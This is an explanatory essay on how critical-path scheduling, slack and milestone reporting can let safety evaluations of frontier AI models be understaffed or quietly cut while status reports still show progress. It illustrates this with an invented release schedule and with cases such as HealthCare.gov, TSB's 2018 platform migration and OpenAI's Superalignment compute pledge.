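# Safety Evaluations in Frontier Model Release Schedules: How Milestone Reports Can Hide Neglected Work

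## Critical paths, slack and milestones in a model release

In project management, a milestone is a dated point in a schedule that a team reports as reached or not reached. Milestones usually show progress only on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, which sets the project's earliest finish date. Tasks outside that chain have slack, meaning they can slip by some days without delaying the finish. Managers commonly move people and equipment away from these tasks to meet milestones, so a project can look on schedule while some of its work goes undone.

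Safety evaluations of AI models may be work of this kind. A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities, behaves in unintended ways or can be misused despite its safeguards. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, rely on these tests before a release. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers now get days with a model where they used to get weeks. Shorter testing time doesn't show that a developer moved staff or computing power away from safety work, and outsiders seldom see the internal schedules that could show it. It helps to start with a schedule in which every number is known.

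### How planners find the critical path

James Kelley of Remington Rand and Morgan Walker of DuPont developed the critical path method between December 1956 and February 1959 to schedule engineering and construction projects, according to *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989). They called the longest chain of dependent tasks the "main chain". The name "critical path" came from the team behind PERT, a similar technique that the US Navy was developing for its Polaris missile.

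A planner starts by listing the tasks, estimating how long each will take and recording which tasks must finish before others can begin. The calculation then runs through the list twice. The forward pass goes from the start of the project to its end and gives each task its earliest dates, on the rule that a task begins the day after the last of its predecessors finishes. The backward pass goes from the finish date to the start and gives each task its latest dates, on the rule that a task must end the day before the first of its successors has to begin. GAO's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015), a handbook from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, sets out the arithmetic in whole days:

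- earliest finish = earliest start + duration − 1
- latest start = latest finish − duration + 1
- slack = latest start − earliest start

The 1 appears because a one-day task that starts on Monday morning also finishes on Monday. A task with zero slack is critical, which means a one-day delay to it delays the whole project by a day unless someone makes up the time later. GAO and most planners call slack "total float".

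Kelley and Walker's *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959) states the same idea by comparing the time available for a job with the time it needs. A job is critical if the two are equal and a "floater" if there is time to spare. Kelley and Walker wanted a basis for what they called management by exception, in which managers act only when work departs from the plan. Their first live test was a $10 million chemical plant with 393 construction jobs, of which only about 10% were critical. The computed schedule was two months shorter than the existing estimate at no extra cost, and speeding up a few critical jobs could save another two months for about 1% more in direct costs. These results explain much of the method's appeal, but the method was also designed from the beginning to give less attention to the other 90% of jobs.

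### An invented release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model at the end of day 35. The durations and staff numbers in this example are invented.

The first task is post-training, which refines a model after its initial training. It takes 10 people 20 days and produces a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. Developers save checkpoints both during and after training, and any of them may differ from the version released to users. The difference can matter a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that capability improvements increasingly come from post-training and other techniques applied after initial training. In the example, the evaluators therefore wait for the checkpoint from day 20.

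Two chains of work then run side by side. In one, 3 people spend 15 days integrating the model into the developer's products. In the other, 4 people spend 10 days on the safety evaluation, and then 5 people spend 3 days writing and reviewing its report. The report goes to a release gate, where named people approve, delay or refuse the model's next stage based on stated evidence. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes a real release gate, under which OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks.

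| Task | People | Duration (days) | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest start | Latest finish | Slack (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | 10 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Product integration | 3 | 15 | 21 | 35 | 21 | 35 | 0 |
| Safety evaluation | 4 | 10 | 21 | 30 | 23 | 32 | 2 |
| Safety report and review | 5 | 3 | 31 | 33 | 33 | 35 | 2 |

Post-training and product integration take 35 days in total and form the critical path. The path through the safety evaluation takes 33 days. To finish by day 35, the report and review must start by day 33. They can start on day 31, so they have 2 days of slack. The evaluation can finish on day 30 and must finish by day 32 for the report to start on time. The evaluators could wait until day 23 for their checkpoint, but post-training has no slack because product integration must begin on day 21.

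The evaluation and the review each have a 2 in the last column, but these are the same two days, because tasks on the same chain share their slack. If the evaluation runs until day 32, the reviewers who read and judge the results start on day 33 and have no room for a delay of their own. *An Algorithm for Identifying and Prioritizing non-Critical Path Schedule Delays* (McShane, 2026) describes the general problem that early tasks on a non-critical path can use up all its slack and make the later ones critical.

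The arithmetic does not use the column for people. Kelley and Walker acknowledged that available manpower and equipment were "conspicuous by their absence" from the basic method, and they adjusted schedules for staffing afterward. One real schedule needed 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and fitting the work to those 8 lengthened the critical path by about 20%. The 2 days of slack in the example likewise depend on 4 evaluators working all 10 days. If one of them leaves for another task, the calculated slack stays at 2 days until somebody revises the estimated duration.

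The example simplifies real practice by covering only the tests that need a checkpoint close to the released version, which are the ones that a release date can leave too little time for. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats testing as continuing throughout development, with early indicators of emerging capabilities as well as tests before launch. A developer that has tested earlier checkpoints will know a good deal by day 20.

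### What "non-critical" means

In scheduling, "critical" refers only to a task's timing, not its importance. GAO warns managers that "an important activity is not necessarily 'critical'". Staff training can be on the critical path even though nobody considers it especially risky. In GAO's sample schedule for building a house, the underground sewer inspection is required even though it has 4 days of slack.

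Experienced planners can also misjudge which tasks are critical in the scheduling sense. At DuPont's chemical plant, the regular scheduling group listed the deliveries it considered critical. Kelley and Walker's calculation covered all 156 items and showed that seven were critical, including three missing from the group's list.

The safety evaluation in the invented release is non-critical only in the scheduling sense, which depends on estimated durations and not on how much the tests matter. The gate requires the evaluation's report, so the developer cannot properly release the model without it. The evaluation has slack because the planners expect it to finish before product integration does. If they had estimated 12 days for it instead of 10, both chains would take 35 days and the project would have two critical paths. If they had estimated 13 days, the release would move to day 36, the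 safety evaluation would be critical and product integration would have a day of slack.

The 2 days of slack also assume that the evaluation finds nothing that needs fixing, but evaluations sometimes do change a release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Suppose the evaluators in the example find a fault on day 30 that takes 5 days to repair and retest. The report and review then end on day 38 and the release is 3 days late, although every task began on its planned date and the evaluation took no longer than planned.

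Good scheduling practice addresses part of this problem. GAO tells managers to also watch "near-critical" tasks, which a small delay would make critical, and suggests that 5 days might be a suitable threshold in a short schedule. By that standard, the safety evaluation needs regular attention from the day it starts. Planners have also had a way to handle uncertain durations since the early 1960s. McShane describes how they simulate a project many times with different durations and count how often each task becomes critical. Safety work is at risk of neglect when managers follow only the tasks with zero slack, or only the milestones, which the critical path method does not require them to do.

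### What milestones show

A milestone marks that something has happened, so it has no duration and uses no staff. GAO advises planners to reserve milestones for major events and deliverables and to give each one clear conditions for completion. The invented release has two obvious candidates, the end of post-training on day 20 and the release on day 35. An executive who sees only these will learn on day 20 that the project is on time and then nothing more until day 35, although the whole safety evaluation takes place between them.

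Adding a milestone for the finished safety report on day 33 would help the developer, provided its completion conditions specify which tests the evaluators must have run. Adding many more milestones would help less. GAO finds that having too many can hide the tasks most likely to cause a delay.

McShane gives an example of how long slack can hide a problem. A team has to process 50 units at one unit a day, and the task has 20 days of slack. The first units take 2 days each. At the first weekly meeting the task is 3 days behind, and the project manager sees 17 days of slack remaining and approves the team's plan to fix the process. A week later the task is 10 days behind, but she is busy with a critical-path delay on another deliverable. In the third week the team concludes that it cannot fix the process and proposes a second production line, which would use up the remaining slack. People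 outside the subproject hear about the delay for the first time. The following week the team learns that no second line will be free for at least 60 days. The task is now 40 days late, and the whole project is 20 days late.

McShane does not think the manager necessarily did anything wrong, since she was working within her slack and attending to her critical path. A safety evaluation at an AI developer could lose attention in the same way, without anyone deciding that safety matters less. McShane's team had to deliver 50 units, so the shortfall was bound to show eventually, but evaluators can run fewer tests than they had planned and still hand in a report on the due date.

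### A late checkpoint and a fixed release date

If post-training overruns, the effect on the evaluators' slack depends on whether the release date can move. If it can, a checkpoint that arrives 2 days late pushes the release to day 37. The safety chain then ends on day 35 and keeps its 2 days of slack.

Now suppose that the developer has already announced day 35 and will not change it. The backward pass still begins from day 35, so the latest dates in the table stay where they were: the evaluation has to start by day 23. Its earliest start, however, moves back with the checkpoint. If the checkpoint is *d* days late, the evaluation can start on day 21 + *d*, and

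slack of the safety chain = 23 − (21 + *d*) = 2 − *d*

A one-day delay in post-training leaves the evaluators with one day of slack, and a two-day delay leaves them with none. After a three-day delay, the slack is −1 day. Negative slack is the time a team must make up to meet a fixed date, so the evaluation and its review would have to fit 13 days of work into 12. This shortfall comes entirely from the post-training team's overrun.

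In such a case, GAO advises looking for ways to recover the time and, if there are none, forecasting a later milestone. It also warns against setting a task's duration by the time left, which it describes as a common mistake. An evaluation team would make this mistake if it decided that its tests take 9 days because only 9 days remain.

Product integration had no slack, so a checkpoint that is *d* days late leaves it with a slack of −*d*. When the checkpoint is one day late, integration is already a day short, while the schedule still shows the safety evaluation with a day to spare. A manager who needs extra people for integration that morning will see 4 evaluators on a task that can apparently wait.

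## How staff, compute and time leave safety work

A longer delay would force the manager to choose between staffing product integration and staffing safety evaluations. Suppose post-training takes 26 days instead of 20 and the developer keeps its release date of day 35. Integration then starts on day 27 and has 9 days instead of 15. It still requires 45 person-days of work (3 people for 15 days), but 3 engineers can do only 27 in 9 days. Five people could do all 45, so the manager moves 2 of the 4 evaluators to integration.

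The safety evaluation's report and review still take 3 days and must start by day 33, so the evaluators have only 6 days, from day 27 to day 32, for work planned at 40 person-days. All 4 evaluators could have done 24 person-days in that time, but the remaining 2 can do only 12. The late checkpoint accounts for 16 of the 28 missing person-days and the transfer for the other 12.

The developer has more choices if the release date can move:

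| Choice | Evaluation work done (person-days) | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Move 2 evaluators and keep the release date | 12 of 40 | Day 35 |
| Lend 2 evaluators to integration for 2 days | 40 of 40 | Day 40 |
| Move nobody | 40 of 40 | Day 41 |
| Move 2 evaluators until integration ends on day 35 | 40 of 40 | Day 44 |
| Move 2 evaluators for good | 40 of 40 | Day 49 |

If nobody moves, the safety report is ready on day 39 and integration finishes on day 41. If 2 evaluators leave for good, the other 2 need 20 days for the tests and finish on day 46, and the review ends on day 49. A long transfer therefore delays the release unless the evaluators leave out tests. A two-day loan helps and is ordinary good management, because it uses the 2 days of slack in the safety schedule before a day-41 release.

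The example assumes that an evaluator gets as much integration work done in a day as an engineer, but newcomers need time to learn. If the evaluators worked at half an engineer's speed, integration would need all 4 of them to finish by day 35, and nobody would be left to run the tests. The example also assumes that a team can divide its work among any number of people, but some tests take a fixed time however many people run them.

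Safety work can lose computing power, or compute, just as it can lose staff. While a developer's chips are busy with a late training run, evaluators can't use them for tests.

### Why the evaluation gives way

It is easy to take staff from the evaluation because it can shrink without visibly failing. If integration gets only 27 of its 45 person-days, the product may not run, and then it can't ship. An evaluation that gets 12 of its 40 person-days still produces results, because the evaluators can run fewer tests, repeat each one fewer times or spend less time on elicitation (getting a model to perform as well as it can).

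Developers will find it harder to shrink the evaluation if the release gate requires specific tests. They can also reduce integration work by dropping features, but customers notice when a promised feature is missing. If a test is never run, people outside the evaluation team may not be able to tell.

The evaluation also comes late in the schedule, after other teams may have overrun. DX's *Time Pressure in Software Development*, a newsletter summary of a research review, reports that studies most often find effects of time pressure in quality assurance. The reviewers suggest this may be partly because testing is traditionally the last phase.

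### Priority for the next launch

*Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development* (Repenning, 2001) models a company that moves its engineers to whichever product is closest to launch. "Fire fighting" here means the unplanned use of engineers to fix problems discovered late in development.

The simulated company launches one product a year, and each takes two years to develop, so two are always under way. In the first year, engineers do concept development, such as finding out what customers want, to prevent mistakes later. In the second, they design and test the product. When engineers are scarce, the product closer to launch gets priority. One project manager explained such a rule by saying that "the only thing they shoot you for is missing product launch".

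The rule has a delayed cost, because the error rate in design work depends on how much early work the engineers did the year before:

error rate = *a* + *b*(1 − *f*)

Here *f* is the share of the early work that engineers complete, *a* is the error rate if they complete all of it, and *b* is the extra error rate if they complete none. Engineers have to redo every faulty task, and a redone task can go wrong again, so *D* design tasks take *D* / (1 − error rate) attempts on average. When the error rate is high, engineers spend time redoing tasks when they should be doing early work on the next product, so that product has a high error rate too.

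In an invented example, early work can either recover or disappear, depending on how much of it the company does at first. The company can do 110 tasks a year, each product needs 20 early tasks and 60 design tasks, and *a* and *b* are both 0.25. If the engineers do all the early work, design takes 80 attempts, and the total of 100 fits within the year. If they do none, design takes 120 attempts, which is more than the company can do in a year. A company that does 40% of its early work in one year can do 50% the next year, then 70%, and then all of it. A company that does only 20% can do less than 5% the next year and none after that.

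A tipping point lies between these two cases, and a temporary overload can push a company past it. In Repenning's simulations, the company recovered from a year with 20% more work than usual. After a year with 25% more, it stayed in fire fighting even though its workload had returned to normal.

The priority rule fits the invented AI release well, since the manager there also moves people to the work that the launch date depends on. The rest of the model fits less well. The company in Repenning's model neglects early work on its next product. Testing takes time but uses no staff, so the model can't show how a test team loses people just before a launch.

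Repenning's model may be a better guide to longer-term safety work, such as building evaluations for the next model or studying how to control more capable systems. If a developer puts this work off during every release, its evaluators could start each new release with weaker tools and more problems. Repenning didn't study AI developers, so applying the model to them is only an extension of it.

### Work that managers can't easily measure

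Rewards can have a similar effect on where people put their effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention among several tasks. In their main case, the cost of effort to a worker depends only on the total. With two tasks, a simplified version of the worker's payoff is

payoff = fixed wage + *p*₁*t*₁ + *p*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂) − cost of risk

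where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the effort on each task, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the bonus rates and *C* is the cost of effort. An extra hour costs the worker the same on either task, so it goes to the task with the higher bonus.

The employer can't always solve this by raising the bonus for the second task. If that task's results are hard to measure, the bonus makes the worker's pay depend partly on luck, and the employer has to compensate the worker for that risk. If nobody can measure the results at all, the employer can't base a bonus on them, and a bonus for the first task draws effort away from the second. A fixed wage may then be the best contract. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention the argument over paying teachers by their students' test scores, where critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

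Anyone can see whether a release went out on day 35, but it is much harder to judge whether a safety evaluation was thorough, especially if it found nothing. If a manager's pay or promotion depends on release dates, the model predicts that the manager will focus on integration. Outsiders seldom see whether AI developers reward their managers this way.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure ones to another. The invented developer already does this, because its evaluators and engineers have separate jobs. But the separation protects the tests only while the evaluators stay in those jobs, and the manager has the authority to move them.

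Effort can also leave a task without the manager's knowledge. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) models developers who care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will damage their careers. They can save time by taking shortcuts that their manager won't notice. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) recounts Austin's example of a team that was running late installing software in a new factory and took a shortcut it knew would eventually crash the system. The team met its deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have.

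*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes Austin's model as a game between two developers. Each has an unrealistic deadline with probability *p* and doesn't know whether the other has one. A developer with an unrealistic deadline can report a delay or take a shortcut. A developer who reports a delay loses *C* in reputation if the other delivers on time. A single shortcut lowers each developer's payoff by *Q*, because poor software harms the company they both work for.

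Suppose one developer never takes shortcuts. She delivers on time whenever her deadline is realistic, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. If her colleague reports a delay, it costs him (1 − *p*)*C* on average, while a shortcut costs him *Q*. He does at least as well by reporting the delay when

(1 − *p*)*C* ≤ *Q*, or *p* ≥ 1 − *Q*/*C*

With *C* = 4 and *Q* = 2, the threshold is 0.5. Below it, both developers in the model take a shortcut whenever their deadline is unrealistic. Above it, missed deadlines are common enough to carry little stigma, and both are better off if they report delays. Austin concluded that adding slack to deadlines doesn't always protect quality and that very demanding deadlines can sometimes protect it better.

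Basten and colleagues tested this prediction in two experiments with students from a German software course. The students chose between abstract options in one and did real programming tasks in the other. Shortcuts became less common when unrealistic deadlines were always present, but the drop came at a higher probability than the model predicts. In a trial session with a threshold of two-thirds, the players didn't settle on reporting delays even at a probability of 0.9.

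Austin's model fits an evaluation team that quietly leaves out tests to finish its report on time. It fits the transfer in the invented release less well, because the manager orders the transfer openly and knows the evaluation will lose people. Austin's remedy also assumes the deadline can slip. If the AI model still goes out on day 35, reporting a delay gives the evaluators no more time.

### Testing before the launch of HealthCare.gov

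HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, is a well-documented case of earlier work running late while the launch date stayed fixed. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, launched it on October 1, 2013, and users immediately ran into outages and malfunctions. *HealthCare.gov* (2016), a case study by the health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), draws on interviews with 86 officials, staff and contractors.

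The project called for several kinds of testing. CGI Federal, the contractor for the core of the system, used a method that calls for building software in small increments and testing each one. End-to-end tests were then supposed to check how all the parts worked together. A senior official also had to authorize each part of the system to operate, with security tests as evidence.

CMS kept changing its requirements for HealthCare.gov well into 2013, so the software arrived late and the time for testing shrank. By August, CMS's technical staff and the contractors knew they wouldn't finish testing the site's functions before the launch. CMS never completed full end-to-end testing. Its technical team told the inspector general's office that launching on time had taken priority over testing for and fixing performance problems.

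On September 24, in the last week before launch, the agency's chief information security officer raised concerns about missing security tests of the core system. On September 26, a limited performance test showed that the site could support far fewer simultaneous users than planned, and CMS asked a contractor to double the computing capacity within 72 hours. The next day, the head of CMS signed an interim authorization that let the system operate for six months on the condition that CMS complete more security testing after the launch.

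Between July 2011 and July 2013, CMS's senior leaders or project managers received 18 detailed written warnings about the project, but the warnings didn't reach everyone who needed them. The consulting firm TurningPoint wrote 11 critical technical reports, which only technical staff saw, while McKinsey presented its recommendations only to senior officials. CMS's leaders never formally discussed a delay. Some staff thought the law required the site to work by October 1, but it required insurance coverage to begin by January 1, 2014.

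Two months before the launch, CMS temporarily moved 60 staff from other work to join the 51 already on the project. Some of those involved felt this was too late because the newcomers had so much to learn. HHS OIG doesn't report that any of the 60 had been testers, or what happened to the work they left. The case is therefore much better evidence of lost testing time than of lost testing staff.

CMS also cut features, including the Spanish-language site. The health secretary worried that the program would lose customers as a result and asked for more call-center support for Spanish speakers. The unfinished tests didn't cause similar concern, and CMS staff didn't seem to consider them a dire problem.

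Besides the missing tests, the project lacked clear leadership, which HHS OIG considers the most critical failure. More testing would also have had limited value without time to fix the faults it revealed. For the second enrollment period, CMS stopped making system changes on October 7, 2014, began end-to-end testing more than five weeks before enrollment opened, and delayed new features that weren't ready.

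The comparison with AI is limited because HealthCare.gov's faults were obvious to users on the first day, whereas an AI model can work well for nearly all its users even if its evaluators missed a dangerous capability.

### Computing power for safety research at OpenAI

OpenAI's Superalignment team is a partial parallel, though it did long-term research rather than testing models for release. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 to work out how to control future AI systems smarter than humans, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work, who said in May 2024 that it had never received anything close to this.

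The team got its computing power from a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely refused. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the problem got worse after OpenAI's board tried to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, a move Sutskever had supported. Another said the team had lacked computing power from the start.

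The pledge's wording made it hard to check. One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained whether it meant 20% in each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. Under the last reading, the team could receive almost nothing for three years without OpenAI breaking its promise. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unofficial summary of a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1% to 2%, often on the oldest hardware. That figure is secondhand and deserves less weight than Kahn's reporting.

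OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment, but it later described the pledge as covering more than one team. When asked in a letter released by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024) whether it would honor the commitment, OpenAI replied that it would continue to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety research over multiple years, as NDTV reported. Altman wrote that the commitment applied to safety efforts "across the entire company".

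Both accounts could be true, because a company can spend a fifth of its computing power on safety while refusing most of one team's requests. But OpenAI made the pledge when it announced the team, so the team had good reason to expect much of that computing power. If the pledge covers the whole company, it is harder for outsiders to check, because the total depends on which work OpenAI counts as safety.

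The team also lost its staff when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 and reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the company said it had moved them into its broader research arm. This could bring safety researchers closer to the models under development, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's result on job design suggests a risk that hard-to-measure safety work will compete with more measurable work for the same people's attention. Other staff left OpenAI altogether. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the people working on long-term risks had left by August of that year.

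These events from 2023 and 2024 concern research on future systems. Kahn doesn't report that OpenAI took evaluators off a model about to launch, which is what the manager does in the invented release. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach to safety that emphasized testing models already in development much more. If OpenAI followed it, evaluations may have gained resources while longer-term research lost them. That would be closer to Repenning's model, in which engineers leave early work on the next product to work on the current one.

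## How a milestone report shows progress while work is missing

The manager in the invented release moves 2 evaluators to product integration, which gets both the product and the safety report finished by day 35. The developer's executives can then receive a status report with every milestone ticked, including "evaluations complete", although the evaluators did only 12 of their 40 planned person-days. Every tick may be accurate, depending on what the developer means by "complete".

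### What counts as complete

Software teams use "definition of done" to mean the conditions that work must meet before anyone may call it finished. Without one, "evaluations complete" can mean that the evaluators ran all the tests they had planned, that the time for testing ran out, or that somebody filed a report. In the example, the time ran out and the reviewers filed a report, so the developer can claim the milestone on either ground even though the evaluators didn't run all the planned tests.

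It also matters who declares the milestone met. The lead evaluator knows which tests the team dropped. The project manager may know only that a report arrived, and, having reassigned the evaluators, has a stake in whether the milestone is declared met. An executive two levels up can't tell which of them declared it met, or why, unless the status report includes this.

An evaluation that ran every planned test gets the same tick as one that ran a third of them, if neither found anything dangerous. A percentage is better than a tick, but it doesn't show which work was left out. The developer could have spent the 12 person-days on a cursory version of every test, or on thorough tests of the model's hacking skills and none of its knowledge of biological weapons. Both come to 30% of the plan, but the first leaves the developer with weak evidence about every risk tested, and the second with no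 evidence about biological weapons.

Even a strict definition fails if the plan can change without notice. Suppose the lead evaluator cuts the list of tests on the morning of day 27 to fit 12 person-days. The team then runs every remaining test and can truthfully report that it completed the plan. GAO says that after a program changes, managers should be able to use the schedule to forecast the effects of "delayed, deleted, and added effort" and to look for ways to recover the time. The 28 missing person-days are deleted effort, so a sound report would compare the finished work with the original plan, list the deleted tests and estimate how long they would take.

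### Measuring the missing work

Planners who want more than a tick often use earned value, a method that credits finished work with the amount budgeted for it. Its usual measure of progress is

schedule performance index = value of work done / value of work planned to date

An index below 1 means that the project has done less work than planned by that date. The invented release has no budget in money, but person-days will do. By day 35 the figures are:

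| Task | Planned (person-days) | Done (person-days) | Index | Credit if every milestone counts in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 200 |
| Product integration | 45 | 45 | 1.00 | 45 |
| Safety evaluation | 40 | 12 | 0.30 | 40 |
| Safety report and review | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 15 |
| Whole project | 300 | 272 | 0.91 | 300 |

All of the shortfall behind the project's index of 0.91 is in the safety evaluation, though an executive might read it as a small shortfall spread over the whole project. If the developer gives the evaluation full credit as soon as somebody declares its milestone met, the index is 1.00 and doesn't show the shortfall.

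The index weights each task by its size. The safety evaluation makes up only 13% of the planned work, so the index would still be 0.87 if the evaluators had run no tests. When a developer spends far more on training than on testing, as this one does, missing tests lower the index only slightly.

The index can rise even while the evaluation is understaffed. When the late checkpoint arrives at the end of day 26, the developer has done 200 of the 242 person-days of work it had planned by then, which gives an index of 0.83. Over the next nine days, the index rises to 0.91. If the manager had left all 4 evaluators in place, the index would have reached only 0.88 by day 35, because integration would be further behind and the reviewers would still be waiting for the test results. The index is therefore higher when the developer reviews an unfinished evaluation than when it finishes the evaluation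 first.

Separate figures for each task would reveal the gap, and the developer needs no extra data to produce them. But these figures can also be too high. Cooper argues in *The rework cycle* that project managers need to understand the quality of completed work as well as its amount. His main concern is undiscovered rework, which is work that a team counts as finished but will have to redo once somebody notices a mistake. He calls earned value highly disciplined if people use it truthfully, but inadequate for complex development projects because it leaves rework out.

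Suppose all 4 evaluators had worked the full 10 days, but a faulty tool had spoiled a quarter of their tests. Without anyone misreporting anything, the evaluation's index would be 1.00 until someone found the fault. The team would then have to repeat 10 person-days of tests.

### Problems that people know about and don't report

Other status reports are wrong because people hold back what they know. *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) covers reports that make a project look better than it is and reports that make it look worse. A lead evaluator who expects to finish late might report that the tests are on schedule, or might exaggerate the delay to get more staff.

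In *The Liar's Club*, Ford and Sterman (2003) studied optimistic progress reporting in product development. The title comes from a major defense contractor, where people used the name for the weekly meetings of project team leaders. Each leader hid that their own part was behind schedule and hoped that someone else would have to admit to a delay first. The schedule would then slip for everybody, and the rest could catch up without taking any blame. A manager at a large carmaker described a similar rule among engineers, who weren't supposed to mention a problem until they had solved it.

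Ford and Sterman describe the club as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both are worse off if both betray than if neither does. The team leaders cooperate with one another by keeping quiet. A leader who exposes another team's problem gains time, because the schedule slips and the other team takes the blame. If all the leaders reveal everything, they all face angry managers. Engineers often work with the same colleagues on one project after another, and expecting to play the game again gives them a reason to keep cooperating. Most researchers who study the game look for ways to encourage cooperation, but here the company needs it to break down.

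To estimate the effects of silence, Ford and Sterman simulated a real project, the development of a specialized computer chip they call Python. The company planned to finish in 39 weeks but had completed only 73% of the work by then. Progress then slowed to half its earlier rate, and the project took 69 weeks.

In the simulation, the people who define, design and prototype the chip find errors as they work. They can send the faulty work back for correction, or they can hide the errors by approving it anyway. The testers at the end hide nothing and find every error that testing can reveal. The two extreme cases come out as follows:

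| Simulated result | Nobody hides errors | Everyone before the test phase hides all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Delay beyond the 39-week plan | 23 weeks | 38 weeks |
| Total work done, as a share of the project's scope | 134% | 200% |
| Errors remaining in the finished product, as a share of scope | Under 1% | 6.8% |

With full concealment, the project seems to advance faster during most of the original 39 weeks. Later, its apparent progress reverses for 10 weeks as testers find errors their colleagues had hidden. A manager who looked only at the early reports would prefer the project with the hidden errors.

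These results come from a model of one project and were not measured in a real company. Ford and Sterman estimated that staff on the actual chip project hid about half the errors they found, because the model needed that figure to match the project's history. Their fieldwork suggested that people often hide more. The direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size, because work built on a hidden error usually has to be redone too.

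The simulation also suggests that hiding errors causes more delay when tasks overlap. Increasing the overlap by 50% shortens the simulated project by almost 30 weeks if nobody hides errors, but by only 11 weeks if everyone does. If the evaluators in the invented AI release find a serious fault on day 28 but don't report it until day 32, the engineers spend those days integrating a checkpoint that may have to change.

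The comparison fails at the test phase. Ford and Sterman's testers are honest and thorough, so most of the hidden errors eventually surface and delay the project. In the invented release, the missing work is itself testing, and no later task checks whether the evaluators did it, so the status report can remain wrong long after the model is on sale.

An outsider who saw only the ticks couldn't tell whether someone had hidden the dropped tests or had reported them accurately in a total that nobody broke down. The difference matters to a developer that wants better reports, because people who fear blame can leave things out of a detailed report as easily as a short one, and even candid reporting won't reveal the missing tests if the index averages the evaluation with other work.

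### TSB's move to a new banking platform

Investigators found elements of both problems at TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB ran on computer systems belonging to its former owner, Lloyds. Sabadell, the Spanish bank that bought TSB in 2015, planned to move it to a new platform that Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and operate. TSB moved its customers over the weekend of April 20–22, 2018, and many of them couldn't use their accounts afterward. According to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the bank's two regulators, TSB received 225,492 complaints over the following year and didn't get back to normal until December 10, 2018. The bank hired the law firm Slaughter and May to review what had happened.

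TSB originally set the move for November 5, 2017. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) describes the first plan as "right-to-left", meaning the planners started from the target date and worked backward. On September 20, 2017, the bank decided that it needed a new plan. Nine days later it announced that the move would take place in the first quarter of 2018, although it was still working out whether it could meet that date. Its board didn't approve the new plan until October 24.

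Slaughter and May thought the board should have questioned this date more closely. *TSB board lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*, an unsigned web copy of a news story, quotes the firm as saying that the directors didn't ask how the bank would be ready only four months later than first planned when some work was as much as seven months behind.

The new plan put more emphasis on testing, but the bank soon fell behind it as well. TSB had planned to run its different kinds of tests mostly one after another. The Financial Conduct Authority found that when the tests ran late, the bank ran some of them at the same time and changed the scope of others. Tech Monitor's *TSB’s Slaughter and May Report* describes how TSB also lowered its targets after internet banking failed to handle the planned load in performance tests. Testing ended on April 17, the day before the board met to consider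 going ahead.

One of the reduced tests covered the platform's two data centers, which ran side by side so that customers would still have a service if one failed. TSB had planned to test the two together, but in the weeks before the move it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the bank made this decision informally, kept no record of it and didn't refer it to anyone more senior. Configuration errors in the two centers later kept customers out of internet and mobile banking. The Financial Conduct Authority thinks the original test would probably have found the problem.

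On April 18, TSB's board considered a 972-page memo that recommended going ahead and included attestations, in which executives vouched for the readiness of their parts of the bank. A separate memo on the performance and reliability tests didn't explicitly state that TSB had left out the joint test of the data centers. The final test report noted the omission for the internet and mobile services, but it arrived only on the afternoon before the meeting.

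TSB had also changed who vouched for the tests. At first, each business department was supposed to attest that testing had shown its requirements were met. In February 2018 the bank decided that the IT department would attest which requirements it had tested, while the other departments would still sign off on the requirements themselves. As far as the Financial Conduct Authority could tell, nobody explicitly told the board about this change, so the directors couldn't consider whether it added any risk.

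The evidence also lost caveats on its way to the board. SABIS wrote to TSB on April 5 that it was confident in the platform, although some tests were unfinished. Its letter relied partly on confirmations from its suppliers, and most of those confirmations listed unfinished tasks or tests. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) recounts that Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, covered SABIS's readiness in one paragraph of his attestation. He wrote that he was satisfied the bank could rely on the letter. The board's 972 pages of papers did not include the letter itself.

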